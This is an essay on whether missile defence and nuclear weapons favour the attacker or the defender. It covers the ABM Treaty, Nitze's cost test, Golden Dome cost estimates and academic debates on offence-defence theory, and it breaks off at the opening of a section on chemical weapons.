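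In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow. The United States built a site to protect missile silos in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, within months of completing it. McGuire thought in 1966 that the attacker's cost advantage could hardly be greater, but expected effective missile defence to become affordable in the 1970s. The treaty prevented either country from fully testing that forecast.

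The treaty limiting missile defences did not stop either country from adding warheads. One reason for putting several warheads on a missile had been to overcome defences. Kent remembers that the Minuteman III missile would have had about the same destructive power with two larger warheads or three smaller ones, and that he preferred three because they would give a Soviet defence more to shoot at. Limiting defences removed one reason for buying more missiles, but several warheads on one missile were also useful for attacking silos.

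### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied lasers, interceptors in orbit and other ways to destroy missiles at any stage of their flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed research but not a nationwide defence, so the administration had to decide what results would justify a change of policy.

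In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed that a missile defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes his explanation that adding to the defence must be cheap enough to leave the other side with no incentive to add to its offence. In 1986 Nitze said that the comparison also covered countermeasures such as decoys. In effect, the marginal cost-exchange ratio had to be below 1. Nitze believed that American technology could not yet achieve this, and some of his critics suspected that he wanted to trade Reagan's missile defence programme away for Soviet concessions. The programme ended in 1993 without producing the shield Reagan had described.

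Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that opponents of missile defence have turned this condition into a veto. He is right that if the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads headed for its cities, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. But as with Schelling's gunman and his bullet, the test concerns whether the Soviets would buy another missile, not whether the Americans should fire an interceptor. If a missile cost less than the defence needed to offset it, the Soviets could restore the threat by buying more, and both countries would be poorer.

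Costlow also objects that the test assumes too much about the opponent. The opponent must know the true cost ratio, want to overcome the defence, have the money to do so and not already believe that it can. Money matters most, because a poor country may be unable to build 200 more missiles even if each costs a tenth as much as the defence against it. Failing the test is a bad reason to reject a defence against such a country. But an opponent that is uncertain about a defence may not hold back. American planners did not know whether the interceptors at Tallinn worked, or even existed, so they prepared for the worst case.

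Russian officials have said they can defeat American defences. If they are right, the existing defences are too small to provoke a large response, so Russia's reaction to them is weak evidence of how it would react to a much larger defence, which is the case Nitze had in mind.

Costlow also complains that nobody applies the test to other weapons. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would cost far less. But a carrier can patrol, attack targets on land and support allies, and it can still do much of this if an enemy buys more anti-ship missiles. A missile defence has fewer other uses, so it loses more of its value when an opponent can cheaply overcome it. It is more like the carrier's own defences, and the test does make sense for those. Nitze himself said that the test applied to other military systems.

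Costlow's best example is a defence that could reliably stop 200 missiles. Even if it failed Nitze's test, it would protect against an accidental launch or a small attack meant to frighten the country into concessions. To get past it, an enemy would have to send more than 200 missiles and risk a full nuclear war. Costlow is right that these benefits could justify the cost of a limited defence, and that calculations tend to leave them out because they are hard to price. But they do not show that the United States could have protected most of its cities from a Soviet Union willing to keep adding missiles. Nitze's test was reasonable for that purpose, and the 1964 defences would have failed it unless the Soviet Union left its missiles bunched together and waited for the Americans to strike.

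### Knowing where each warhead is going

Better information can improve the ratio without adding interceptors. In 1991 American planners wanted to know how a small Soviet defence, intended for missiles from countries to the south, would affect an American attack. Kent considered 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, against 1,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets. He gave the targets a total value of 1,000 units and assumed that value was concentrated as in his earlier example, with the richest *n* targets holding a share equal to √(*n*/1,000).

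If the defenders cannot tell where each warhead is going, they shoot at random, stopping 140 warheads on average and saving 140 units. If they can use radar to work out each warhead's destination in time, they fire only at those heading for the 200 richest targets. These targets contain about 45 per cent of the total value, or 2.25 units each, so stopping 140 warheads saves 315 units.

Suppose the attacker replaces 20 of the warheads with 400 light balloons, so the defenders face 1,380 objects. If they cannot tell the balloons from the warheads or see where anything is going, their interceptors save about 100 units. Another ten survive because the attacker has 20 fewer warheads, for a total of 110. If 800 balloons fit in the space of those 20 warheads, the total falls to 88.

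Kent therefore advised against allowing the Soviet Union to build radars in its north, where they could track American warheads early enough to sort them. The 315 units in his example are the most the defence could expect to save, because he kept one warhead aimed at every target. An attacker who knew the defenders could sort warheads might aim several at the richest targets and ignore the poorest. As with the Army's plan for Nike-X, the result depends on which side is last to adapt to the other's plans.

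## Have new technologies made missile defence affordable?

In 2004 and 2012, analysts estimating the cost of space-based missile interceptors assumed a launch price of about $10,000 a pound. By 2025 the average was about $1,200, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Sensors and computers have also improved, and the United States is no longer bound by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it left in 2002. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the whole country against missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China.

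New technology has made missile defence cheaper, but stopping a nuclear missile still costs far more than building one. It is harder to say whether a defence against a few missiles is still worth buying. All these missile attacks would aim to do damage, such as destroying a city, rather than to take territory.

### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn for only the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. During that time satellites can easily detect the flame, and the missile, its warheads and its decoys are still a single target. But an interceptor must be close enough to reach the missile before the engines stop. Aircraft or drones near North Korea might be close enough. Many Russian and Chinese missiles are too far inland for that, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit. A hit may also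 leave the warhead intact. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, warn that the warhead could then fall short of its target and explode in an allied country.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for interceptors at two sites, in Alaska and California, to cover the whole United States. But the defence must distinguish the warhead from decoys and from debris such as the spent rocket stage and scraps of insulation. Shooting at the wrong object is expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that one type of American kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that hits the target, costs about $60 million in today's money, not counting the rocket that carries it.

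The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute. The air slows the decoys, but an interceptor can protect only the area around it. The Army expects to spend about $3.5 billion to defend the Pacific island of Guam. At a hearing in April 2026, Senator Angus King calculated that $175 billion, then the best-known price for Golden Dome, would pay for only 50 such defences.

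General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that Guam needs a self-contained defence but the mainland does not. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), he compares the country to a museum, where securing the perimeter is cheaper than guarding every jewel separately. This is a good reason not to multiply the cost of Guam's defence by the number of American cities. But a national perimeter has to intercept missiles in the boost or midcourse phase, and if it fails, most cities will have no defence of their own.

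### Why most interceptors are out of reach

Because interceptors in orbit keep moving, most are out of range of any given launch. Stein and colleagues estimate how many a defender needs with a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 for an earlier plan to put interceptors in orbit. If an interceptor flies at speed *v* and has time *t* before the missile's engines stop, it can cover a circle of radius *vt*. The satellites spread out over the part of the Earth between latitudes *L* north and south. Dividing that area by the area of the circle gives the number of satellites in orbit for each one in range:

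4 sin *L* × (*R* / *vt*)²

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. The time *t* is shorter than the missile's burn time because the defender first has to detect the launch, work out where the missile is going and choose an interceptor. The table assumes that these steps take 30 seconds, that interceptors fly at 4 kilometres a second and that the satellites cover North Korea.

| Missile | Burn time | Time left for the interceptor | Distance it can cover | Satellites in orbit for each one in range |
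|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean, liquid fuel | 289 seconds | 259 seconds | 1,036 km | 103 |
| North Korean, solid fuel | 170 seconds | 140 seconds | 560 km | 352 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning | 100 seconds | 70 seconds | 280 km | 1,410 |

Four fast-burning missiles launched together would therefore require more than 5,600 satellites, even with only one shot at each. This method underestimates the number needed because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. The American Physical Society's minimums for the two real missiles, 400 and 1,600, are about four times as high as the method's estimates.

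Because the formula squares the time, a small change to the missile can be very expensive for the defender. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were made 5 per cent heavier. Some Chinese missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. Shortening that to 100 would leave the interceptor 70 seconds instead of 160, and the defender would need about five times as many satellites.

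The defender can gain time by reacting faster. Against the 170-second missile, cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed by about a third. But 15 seconds leaves almost no time for a person to decide whether to fire, and an automatic system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

### About $74 billion for each missile

On 12 May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put the 20-year price of a defence meeting the aims of Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion at 2026 prices, including development and running costs. Interceptors in orbit accounted for 60 per cent of this. The Pentagon had not released its own design, so CBO based its estimate on a plausible design its analysts devised.

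TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes details of the system, which would keep 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. Only 20 interceptors, or one in 390, would need to be in range at the time. Each satellite would cost $22 million on average. The thin air at 300 to 500 kilometres would drag it down within about five years, so the United States would have to buy roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years. This part of the system would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it could engage at once.

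North Korea does not publish the price of its missiles. Pentagon analysts estimated in 1964 that a Soviet missile cost $25 million, which is roughly $250 million after inflation. At that price, ten missiles would cost $2.5 billion, and the defence would cost about 300 times as much. If keeping the missiles ready for 20 years tripled their cost, the defence would still cost about 100 times as much.

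These are average costs, but the marginal cost is nearly as high. To engage an eleventh missile launched with the other ten, the United States would need about 780 more satellites in orbit. Including replacements, that comes to about 3,000 satellites over 20 years, at a cost of $66 billion. At that cost, the defence would fail Nitze's test by a very wide margin.

The ratio leaves out several factors, some of which favour the defence. The satellites could engage more than ten missiles in total if the launches were far apart in time or place. Destroying a missile in the boost phase also removes its decoys, which makes the later layers more effective. The ratio also excludes the value of the city that the missile would have destroyed.

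It also makes the defence look more effective than it is, because engaging a missile only means shooting at it. If each interceptor works 70 per cent of the time and misses are independent, two shots at each missile would stop all ten only 39 per cent of the time. Later layers of defence would have to stop any that got through.

### What the physicists found about North Korea

The American Physical Society's study considered only North Korean missiles, either one alone or ten in quick succession. It left out missiles with several warheads and the much larger Russian and Chinese forces. Even so, it concluded that the capabilities of current American defences were low and would probably stay low for the next 15 years. The United States had by then spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, without showing that any system worked against a realistic attack by intercontinental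 missiles.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the physicists estimated that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles would take 40,000 interceptors in orbit, and that building and launching the first set could cost about $1 trillion. That is $25 million per interceptor, close to CBO's $22 million, so the two estimates differ mainly in how many interceptors are needed. CBO's lower number probably depends on a fast reaction, since Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that CBO assumed a delay of about 15 seconds.

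North Korea may already be able to exceed the limit of ten. The American Physical Society thinks it probably has more than a dozen liquid-fuelled missiles that can reach at least part of the United States, as well as the newer solid-fuelled type. A parade in February 2023 included 12 mobile launchers for the largest model. Launching more than ten missiles almost simultaneously would still be difficult, and some might fail, as several have in tests. In June 2024 North Korea also tested what it described as a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests the test failed.

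### The Pentagon's lower price

In his prepared statement for the April hearing, Guetlein (2026) estimated that Golden Dome would cost about $185 billion by its completion in 2035. This was the $175 billion Trump announced in 2025, plus $10 billion to speed up work in space. Guetlein has said that outside analysts misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different numbers of years. Without interceptors in orbit, CBO's 20-year figure would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026), or about $22 billion a year. The Pentagon's figure comes to $18.5 billion a year if it covers ten years, so the Pentagon may have in mind something like CBO's system with few or no interceptors in orbit. CBO also suggests that the Pentagon's system may be smaller or draw money from other parts of the defence budget. Independent estimates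 vary widely for the same reasons. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected anything from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Guetlein acknowledged to the senators that firing a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons is "economically untenable" in the long term. He hopes that new technology, including lasers, will make each interception much cheaper. He has also told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce the orbiting boost-phase interceptors if it cannot do so affordably.

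In 2025 CBO calculated that lower launch prices had reduced the cost of its cheapest option for interceptors in orbit from $264 billion to $161 billion over 20 years. That option was a much smaller system, designed to stop one or two liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles. Further cuts in launch prices would save little. The 2026 estimate already assumes a price of $500 per kilogram, lower than typical prices today, and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the interceptors in orbit.

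The satellites themselves would have to become much cheaper. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed a system of 2,000 satellites that works out at about $12 million each. Stein and colleagues assume $1.3 million each, which they call a best case that is unlikely to come true. Even at that price, and with launch adding about $1 million per satellite, each additional missile would cost the defender about $7 billion, nearly 30 times the assumed price of the missile.

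### Is a small defence worth a bad ratio?

Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for space policy, argued instead at the hearing that the defence would protect things of "truly incalculable value" and that failing to defend the country would cost infinitely more. Schelling made the same argument about a nylon vest.

A rough calculation of this "incalculable" loss can help in choosing between defences. The American Physical Society says that a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city. If the government values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, not counting buildings. CBO's whole system would cost about $60 billion a year, so it would be worth the money if it lowered the annual chance of losing a city by at least 0.6 percentage points. Without interceptors in orbit, it would cost about $22 billion a year and would need to lower the chance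 by only 0.22 points.

Nobody knows the true chance of such an attack, and a defence that often failed would be worth its price only if the danger were larger. Still, the calculation shows that a government could reasonably buy a limited defence at a ratio of 100 to 1 or worse. The choice should depend on whether the same money would reduce the danger more if spent on something else, such as more interceptors on the ground.

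Costlow gives two uses for a limited defence, stopping an accidental launch and stopping a small attack meant to win concessions. The first is the stronger case, because an accidental launch would probably involve only one or a few missiles, and nobody would have planned it to get past the defence. An example of the second comes from a speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, who imagined China firing a single shot to test American resolve during an invasion of Taiwan.

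Doubt about whether missiles will get through may also discourage a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Suppose an attacker wants to be 90 per cent sure of destroying a command centre, and any warhead that reaches it will destroy it. With no defence, one reliable missile is enough. If the defence stops each missile half the time, independently, the attacker needs four. Even a defence that is far from perfect can therefore complicate the plan. The 2022 *Missile Defense Review*, a Pentagon policy document, listed creating such uncertainty among the purposes of the existing defences.

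The opponent can remove much of the doubt by building more missiles, and CBO thinks countries such as North Korea might do so. The American Physical Society says that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but that opponents begin to respond earlier, as soon as they see it coming.

### How Russia and China have responded

In the 1980s, Soviet scientists proposed countering orbiting interceptors by attacking the satellites and by making missiles harder to stop. Chinese officials later said they would do the same. Russia and China have since tested missiles that can destroy satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that an attacker using small missiles against undefended interceptors in orbit would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. Stein and colleagues think the missiles Russia and China have tested are much more expensive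 than the ones in that study, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

Russia has given at least five mobile missile divisions a laser that can blind satellites, and American officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Detonating one there could damage many satellites at once, including those of countries not involved in the war.

Some changes to Russian missiles make boost-phase defence harder. The Topol-M burns out faster than its predecessor. In 2017 Russia tested a version in which each warhead has its own small engine, so that an interceptor arriving after the main engines stop can hit only one warhead. President Vladimir Putin has suggested that the new Sarmat missile could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding many American radars. Russia has also fielded the Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres instead of following a predictable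 path.

China has built about 320 silos in three fields. Stein and colleagues calculate that a defence against missiles from the densest field would need several thousand interceptors in orbit under the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under others. China has also tested a weapon that enters orbit before coming down on its target.

It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to American defences. Solid-fuelled missiles in silos burn quickly, but they are also faster to launch, which is useful even without a defence to overcome. Guetlein presents the same Russian and Chinese weapons as the reason for Golden Dome. Berkowitz told the senators that Russia and China object to American defences because they want to keep the ability to threaten the United States, and that both have defences of their own. According to CBO, either country could overwhelm the office's notional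 system with its existing missiles, although both might still build more to be safe.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The Pentagon has since narrowed its aims. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). This is much closer to the limited defence for which the economic case is strongest than to the shield against all opponents in Trump's order. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing radars and interceptors. The second, due in 2035, depends on new technology such as lasers.

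Twelve companies are competing to build the orbital interceptors. By August they had passed the first of four stages, which involved ground tests. For the second, they must show in flight that their designs can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Flights will begin in 2027. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will receive another $40 million. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to buy a full set of interceptors.

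Congress had provided $5.6 billion for these interceptors in 2025. For 2027, Trump requested another $18 billion for Golden Dome in a separate spending bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune indicated that the money was unlikely to come.

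## Why are nuclear weapons also said to favour the defender?

A country that cannot afford to protect its cities from nuclear missiles may still be very hard to conquer. The political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz, Stephen Van Evera and Charles Glaser all hold that nuclear weapons help the defender. Their view can be consistent with the Pentagon's 1964 studies, which found that an extra missile cost less to build than to stop, because those studies dealt with damage to cities rather than conquest.

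### Punishing an invader without stopping one

Suppose a country has a weak army and 100 nuclear missiles. Its neighbour has 1,000 missiles and a much better army, which could reach the country's capital in a week. Before invading, the neighbour has to consider the cities it would lose in retaliation. It could avoid that loss by intercepting the 100 missiles, which is too expensive, or by destroying them before launch. If it can do neither, it would lose more than it gained by conquering the country, so its better army is of little use. Van Evera concludes that nuclear weapons have made conquest among great powers virtually impossible, and that even lesser powers can now defend themselves against much stronger enemies.

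The defender in this example cannot stop a tank or a missile, and is safe only because its neighbour's cities are vulnerable too. Jervis made the same point about all-out war between the superpowers, which neither could win because neither could protect itself. A cheap and reliable missile defence could therefore make conquest easier if the stronger army had it.

The argument also requires a second-strike force, one that would survive a first attack, to cost less than the weapons needed to destroy it. The 1964 prices show why it usually did. Suppose the Soviet Union had put 100 missiles in separate silos. If each American missile had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and misses were independent, the United States would have had to aim eight at each silo for a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. That would have taken 800 missiles at $12 million each, or $9.6 billion, against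 $2 billion for the Soviet force. Here the attacker, rather than the defender, has to succeed every time, because one surviving missile can destroy a city.

Jervis estimated in 1978 that the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and that most of this was insurance against extreme scenarios.

Careless deployment can reverse the defender's advantage. Fearon (1997) points out in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that nuclear weapons would favour the attacker if countries kept them on bombers crowded together on exposed airfields, because whoever struck first might destroy the other's whole force. Bombers are still exposed in this way. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that its agents had brought close by lorry, and American officials estimated that about ten aircraft were destroyed.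 The attack didn't touch Russia's silos and submarines, so Russia's ability to retaliate hardly changed.

### Are hidden missiles becoming easier to find?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that second-strike forces are losing their protection, because weapons have become more accurate and sensors have improved. Accuracy matters so much because of how the chance of destroying a silo depends on it:

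1 − 0.5^((*r*/*d*)²)

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *d* is the typical miss, the distance of the target within which half the warheads land. If both are 150 metres, a warhead that works has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If the typical miss falls to 75 metres, the chance rises to 94 per cent. In 2017 Lieber and Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by the time they wrote.

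Such improvements can reverse the cost comparison for silos. If the American missiles of 1964 had succeeded 90 per cent of the time, three per silo would have been enough, for $3.6 billion. If each missile had also carried three separately aimed warheads without costing more, 100 missiles would have been enough, for $1.2 billion, which is less than the Soviet Union would have paid for its silos and missiles.

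The owner can respond by putting missiles on lorries. A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where a satellite detected it half an hour ago, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, covering that area takes about 70 warheads. But if the attacker can track the launcher and redirect warheads until six minutes before they arrive, the launcher can move only five kilometres in the time left, and about three warheads would cover most of the area. Lieber and Press think that satellites, drones and faster image processing are bringing attackers closer to being able to do this. A country with few launchers and few roads, such as North Korea, is the most vulnerable.

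Countries with mobile missile launchers also have cheap ways to protect them. They can build dummy launchers, hide real ones in tunnels, jam radar satellites or move all their launchers out of their garages when a crisis begins. An attacker has to use as many warheads on a convincing dummy as on a real launcher. Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, because China could offset the effort and a crisis would become more dangerous.

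Submarines are even harder to find, because sea water blocks light and radar and searchers have to rely mainly on sound. But during the Cold War the US Navy often followed noisy Soviet submarines without their crews knowing. Suppose a country keeps three submarines at sea and its enemy knows where each one is 90 per cent of the time. If the chances of locating each are independent, the enemy knows where all three are only 73 per cent of the time. It then has to sink them almost simultaneously, and if it fails to sink one, that submarine may still have 16 missiles. But a breakthrough in detection could expose all three at once, just as a shared design flaw can make every interceptor miss.

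Lieber and Press are right that the owner of a second-strike force has to keep spending to keep it safe as sensors improve. It is less clear that conquest has become easier, because a leader who is 95 per cent sure of destroying every missile still faces a one in 20 chance of losing cities. The more immediate danger is that the owner of a vulnerable force may fire early in a crisis for fear of losing it. Blagden suggests that countries can reduce this danger by arranging their forces so that neither side gains much by moving first.

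### Nuclear states that came under attack

Several countries have attacked nuclear states anyway. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Each attacker wanted land that was disputed or that the other side had occupied. Argentina's rulers knew that Britain could hardly threaten to destroy Buenos Aires over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

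Ukraine's invasion of the Kursk region in August 2024 is a harder case, because Kursk is undisputed Russian territory. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, yet it took hundreds of square kilometres and held some of them for months. Russia recovered the land with conventional forces. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel since 2024, but it has not tried to take territory.

These wars are consistent with the claim that nuclear weapons protect a state from outright conquest, but they contradict the broader claim that the weapons protect all its territory or keep it from being bombed. Even the narrower claim rests on limited evidence. Nobody has conquered a nuclear state, but only about ten countries have ever had the weapons, and most of them also had large armies, strong allies or an ocean between them and their enemies.

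The threat of retaliation also deters only opponents who believe it and have something to lose. A group with no territory may offer no target, and a leader who expects to die anyway may not care. Waltz thought such problems manageable. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, describes his dispute with the political scientist Scott Sagan. Waltz held that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", and he welcomed the gradual spread of the weapons. Sagan objected that Waltz relied too much on the assumption that states are under strong pressure to act rationally, and he expected that India and Pakistan would eventually use nuclear weapons against each other.

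So far they have not. In May 2025 they exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days and then agreed to stop. Waltz's supporters can cite the restraint as evidence, while Sagan's can cite the strikes. The longer record cannot settle the matter either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 46 per cent. An annual risk of 1 per cent would be serious even if the weapons had prevented several conventional wars.

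Building nuclear weapons can also invite an attack before they are ready. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. A state that tries to build a nuclear weapon may alarm its enemies for years before it can retaliate.

### Does easy conquest cause war?

If nuclear weapons keep the peace by making conquest unprofitable, it seems to follow that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Jervis argued this in 1978, and Van Evera extended the argument to ten effects. Some involve temptation, since even a fairly peaceful government may attack when victory is easy. Others involve fear, since a state that cannot defend its borders wants a buffer beyond them. Such a state also fights harder to stop its neighbours from growing, because a rival can use one small conquest to make the next.

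When a small advantage in forces can decide a war, a surprise attack is more useful, and a state in decline has a stronger reason to fight before its rival overtakes it. Governments keep more secrets, build weapons faster and distrust agreements. They are also more likely to seize something suddenly and dare the other side to respond. They buy offensive forces because those work best, which makes conquest even easier.

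Van Evera thinks the mere belief that conquest is easy has the same effects. His main example is the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways gave defenders an enormous advantage, but European leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly, and Russia and France mobilised early for fear of being caught unprepared. He finds that war in Europe since 1789 correlated loosely with the real balance between attack and defence, and very closely with leaders' beliefs about it. He also cites ancient China, where conscripted infantry armies and better siege engines made conquest easier and war grew more violent. About 200 states in the eighth century BCE had become seven by the late fifth century and one by 221 BCE.

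Fearon doubts the European result because Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance. In Van Evera's account of the nineteenth century, nearly all the variation in the balance comes from whether Britain and Bismarck were restraining potential aggressors. Saying that such diplomacy brings peace is close to saying that states avoid war when they act to avoid it. Alliances may also be a response to the danger, so easy conquest could bring peace by frightening states into joining forces.

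Fearon prefers to judge the balance by how wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition as a sign that defence was strong and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that offence was. By this test defence was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914, yet the earlier period had more wars, and they were bloodier on average. He does find two facts that support the usual view that strong defence makes war less likely. States that share a border have fought each other much more often than distant ones, and the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since nuclear weapons appeared.

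He argues that the nineteenth century was peaceful because easy conquest makes war a bigger gamble. A king who lost a war in the eighteenth century might give up a border province, but after Napoleon a defeated king might lose his throne. This could help peace if leaders dislike risk. In a simple example, two states each hold 50 of 100 districts, and each leader values his districts at the square root of their number. If war is equally likely to gain or lose a leader five districts, fighting is worth as much to him as holding 49.9 for certain, so he will concede almost nothing to avoid it. If war instead leaves one side with all 100 and the other with none, an even chance of winning is worth only 25 districts, and both leaders do better with any division that gives each more than 25.

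The same example shows how Jervis and Van Evera could be right. Suppose whoever attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of taking everything. Each leader would then need at least 64 of the 100 districts to accept peace, so no division could satisfy both. With these preferences, this is true whenever the attacker's chance is above about 71 per cent. Whether stronger offence brings war therefore depends on whether it mainly raises the stakes or mainly rewards moving first.

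Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of leaders who urged caution because conquest was easy. That is a fair point about motives, though leaders may feel a danger without writing it down. Fearon compares only two periods, and the French Revolution changed governments, armies and economies as well as the ease of conquest, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

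Blagden describes a further bias in studies of actual wars. Wars begin only when at least one side thinks an attack has a good enough chance of success, so the record omits attacks that leaders considered and rejected. He argues that rivalry has political causes and that the offence-defence balance affects whether rivals act on it. In 1940 Germany drove the British army out of France but could not follow it across the Channel, because the sea and the Royal Navy made an immediate attack impractical, even though Germany's hostility had not diminished. This modest version of the theory fits the evidence better than any claim that easy conquest alone causes war.

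### When neither side has the advantage

Even if strong offence makes war more likely, it may not be the worst situation. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner takes over the loser permanently and no longer needs an army. If the attacker has forces *A* and the defender has forces *D*, the attacker wins with probability

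*mA* / (*mA* + *D*)

The number *m* measures offensive advantage. If *m* is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's forces for an even chance, and if *m* is one third, the attacker needs three times the defender's. A war is a series of operations, each with a probability of 1/(*m* + 1) of ending in stalemate and leading to another.

| Offensive advantage (*m*) | Attacker's chance with equal forces | Increase if the attacker adds 10% to its forces | Average number of operations |
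|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 0.8 points | 11 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.8 points | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.4 points | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.7 points | 1.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

When defence is very strong, neither state attacks and both can manage with small armies, which is the best outcome. As offence improves, each needs more arms to deter the other, and eventually no affordable amount is enough. Near the middle, extra forces make the most difference to who wins, so both states spend heavily, and the wars they fight are long. When offence is very strong, war is almost certain, but the side that attacks has such an advantage that larger armies add little, and one operation usually decides the matter. Bressler and colleagues therefore find that the two states' combined welfare is highest with strong defence, lowest in the middle and somewhat better again with strong offence. (Their printed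 formula for the cost of a war inverts the average number of operations, but their explanation follows the correct version.)

Their historical examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot show how often the pattern holds. Two of Napoleon's campaigns fit it well. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia's distances and poor farmland favoured the defender, so in 1812 he spent months assembling 685,000 men, and lost most of them.

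Japan supports the model only in part. For more than a century its warlords could rarely hold what they conquered. Siege cannon and permanent armies then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and a long peace followed after 1600. But in the model a winner has no one left to fight, which is rarely true of a real country. The second of the three leaders, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, finished his conquests in 1590 with a huge idle army and sent it into Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

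The model also measures welfare by adding up the gains of states, not of people. A conquered state receives nothing, and the model leaves out how the winner treats its inhabitants. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that conquest may entrench a bad government and that a voluntary federation would be better than a war. They do not recommend conquering the world, and they warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory but ended up in years of attrition.

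The model treats nuclear weapons as a cost of war and not as part of the balance. A state prefers peace even to certain victory if the cost of winning is greater than

*g*/2 + *wt*

Here *g* is the value of whatever the two states are disputing, which they split equally in peacetime, *t* is the value of ruling the other's territory, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the future. If *g* is 0.4, *t* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.9, measured as shares of a state's yearly resources, the threshold is 0.65. The winner's losses in a conventional war may well be below that. Losses from a nuclear reply could easily be above it, and then neither state attacks, however strong offence becomes. This holds only while both states' second-strike forces would survive an attack. If one side could destroy the other's missiles first, the winner's losses would again be small, and the same weapons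 would give the attacker an extreme advantage.

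## Did chemical weapons favour the attacker?

Armies found a cheap way to protect soldiers from poison gas, unlike cities from nuclear missiles, for which no cheap defence exists. They had crude masks within weeks of the first large attack and good ones within two years. Gas then became a poor weapon for killing trained troops, although it still slowed them down and wore them out. People without masks were in much greater danger. Armies used gas mainly to help take or hold ground, whereas attacks on civilians were meant to kill, frighten or drive people out.

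### From Ypres to the box respirator

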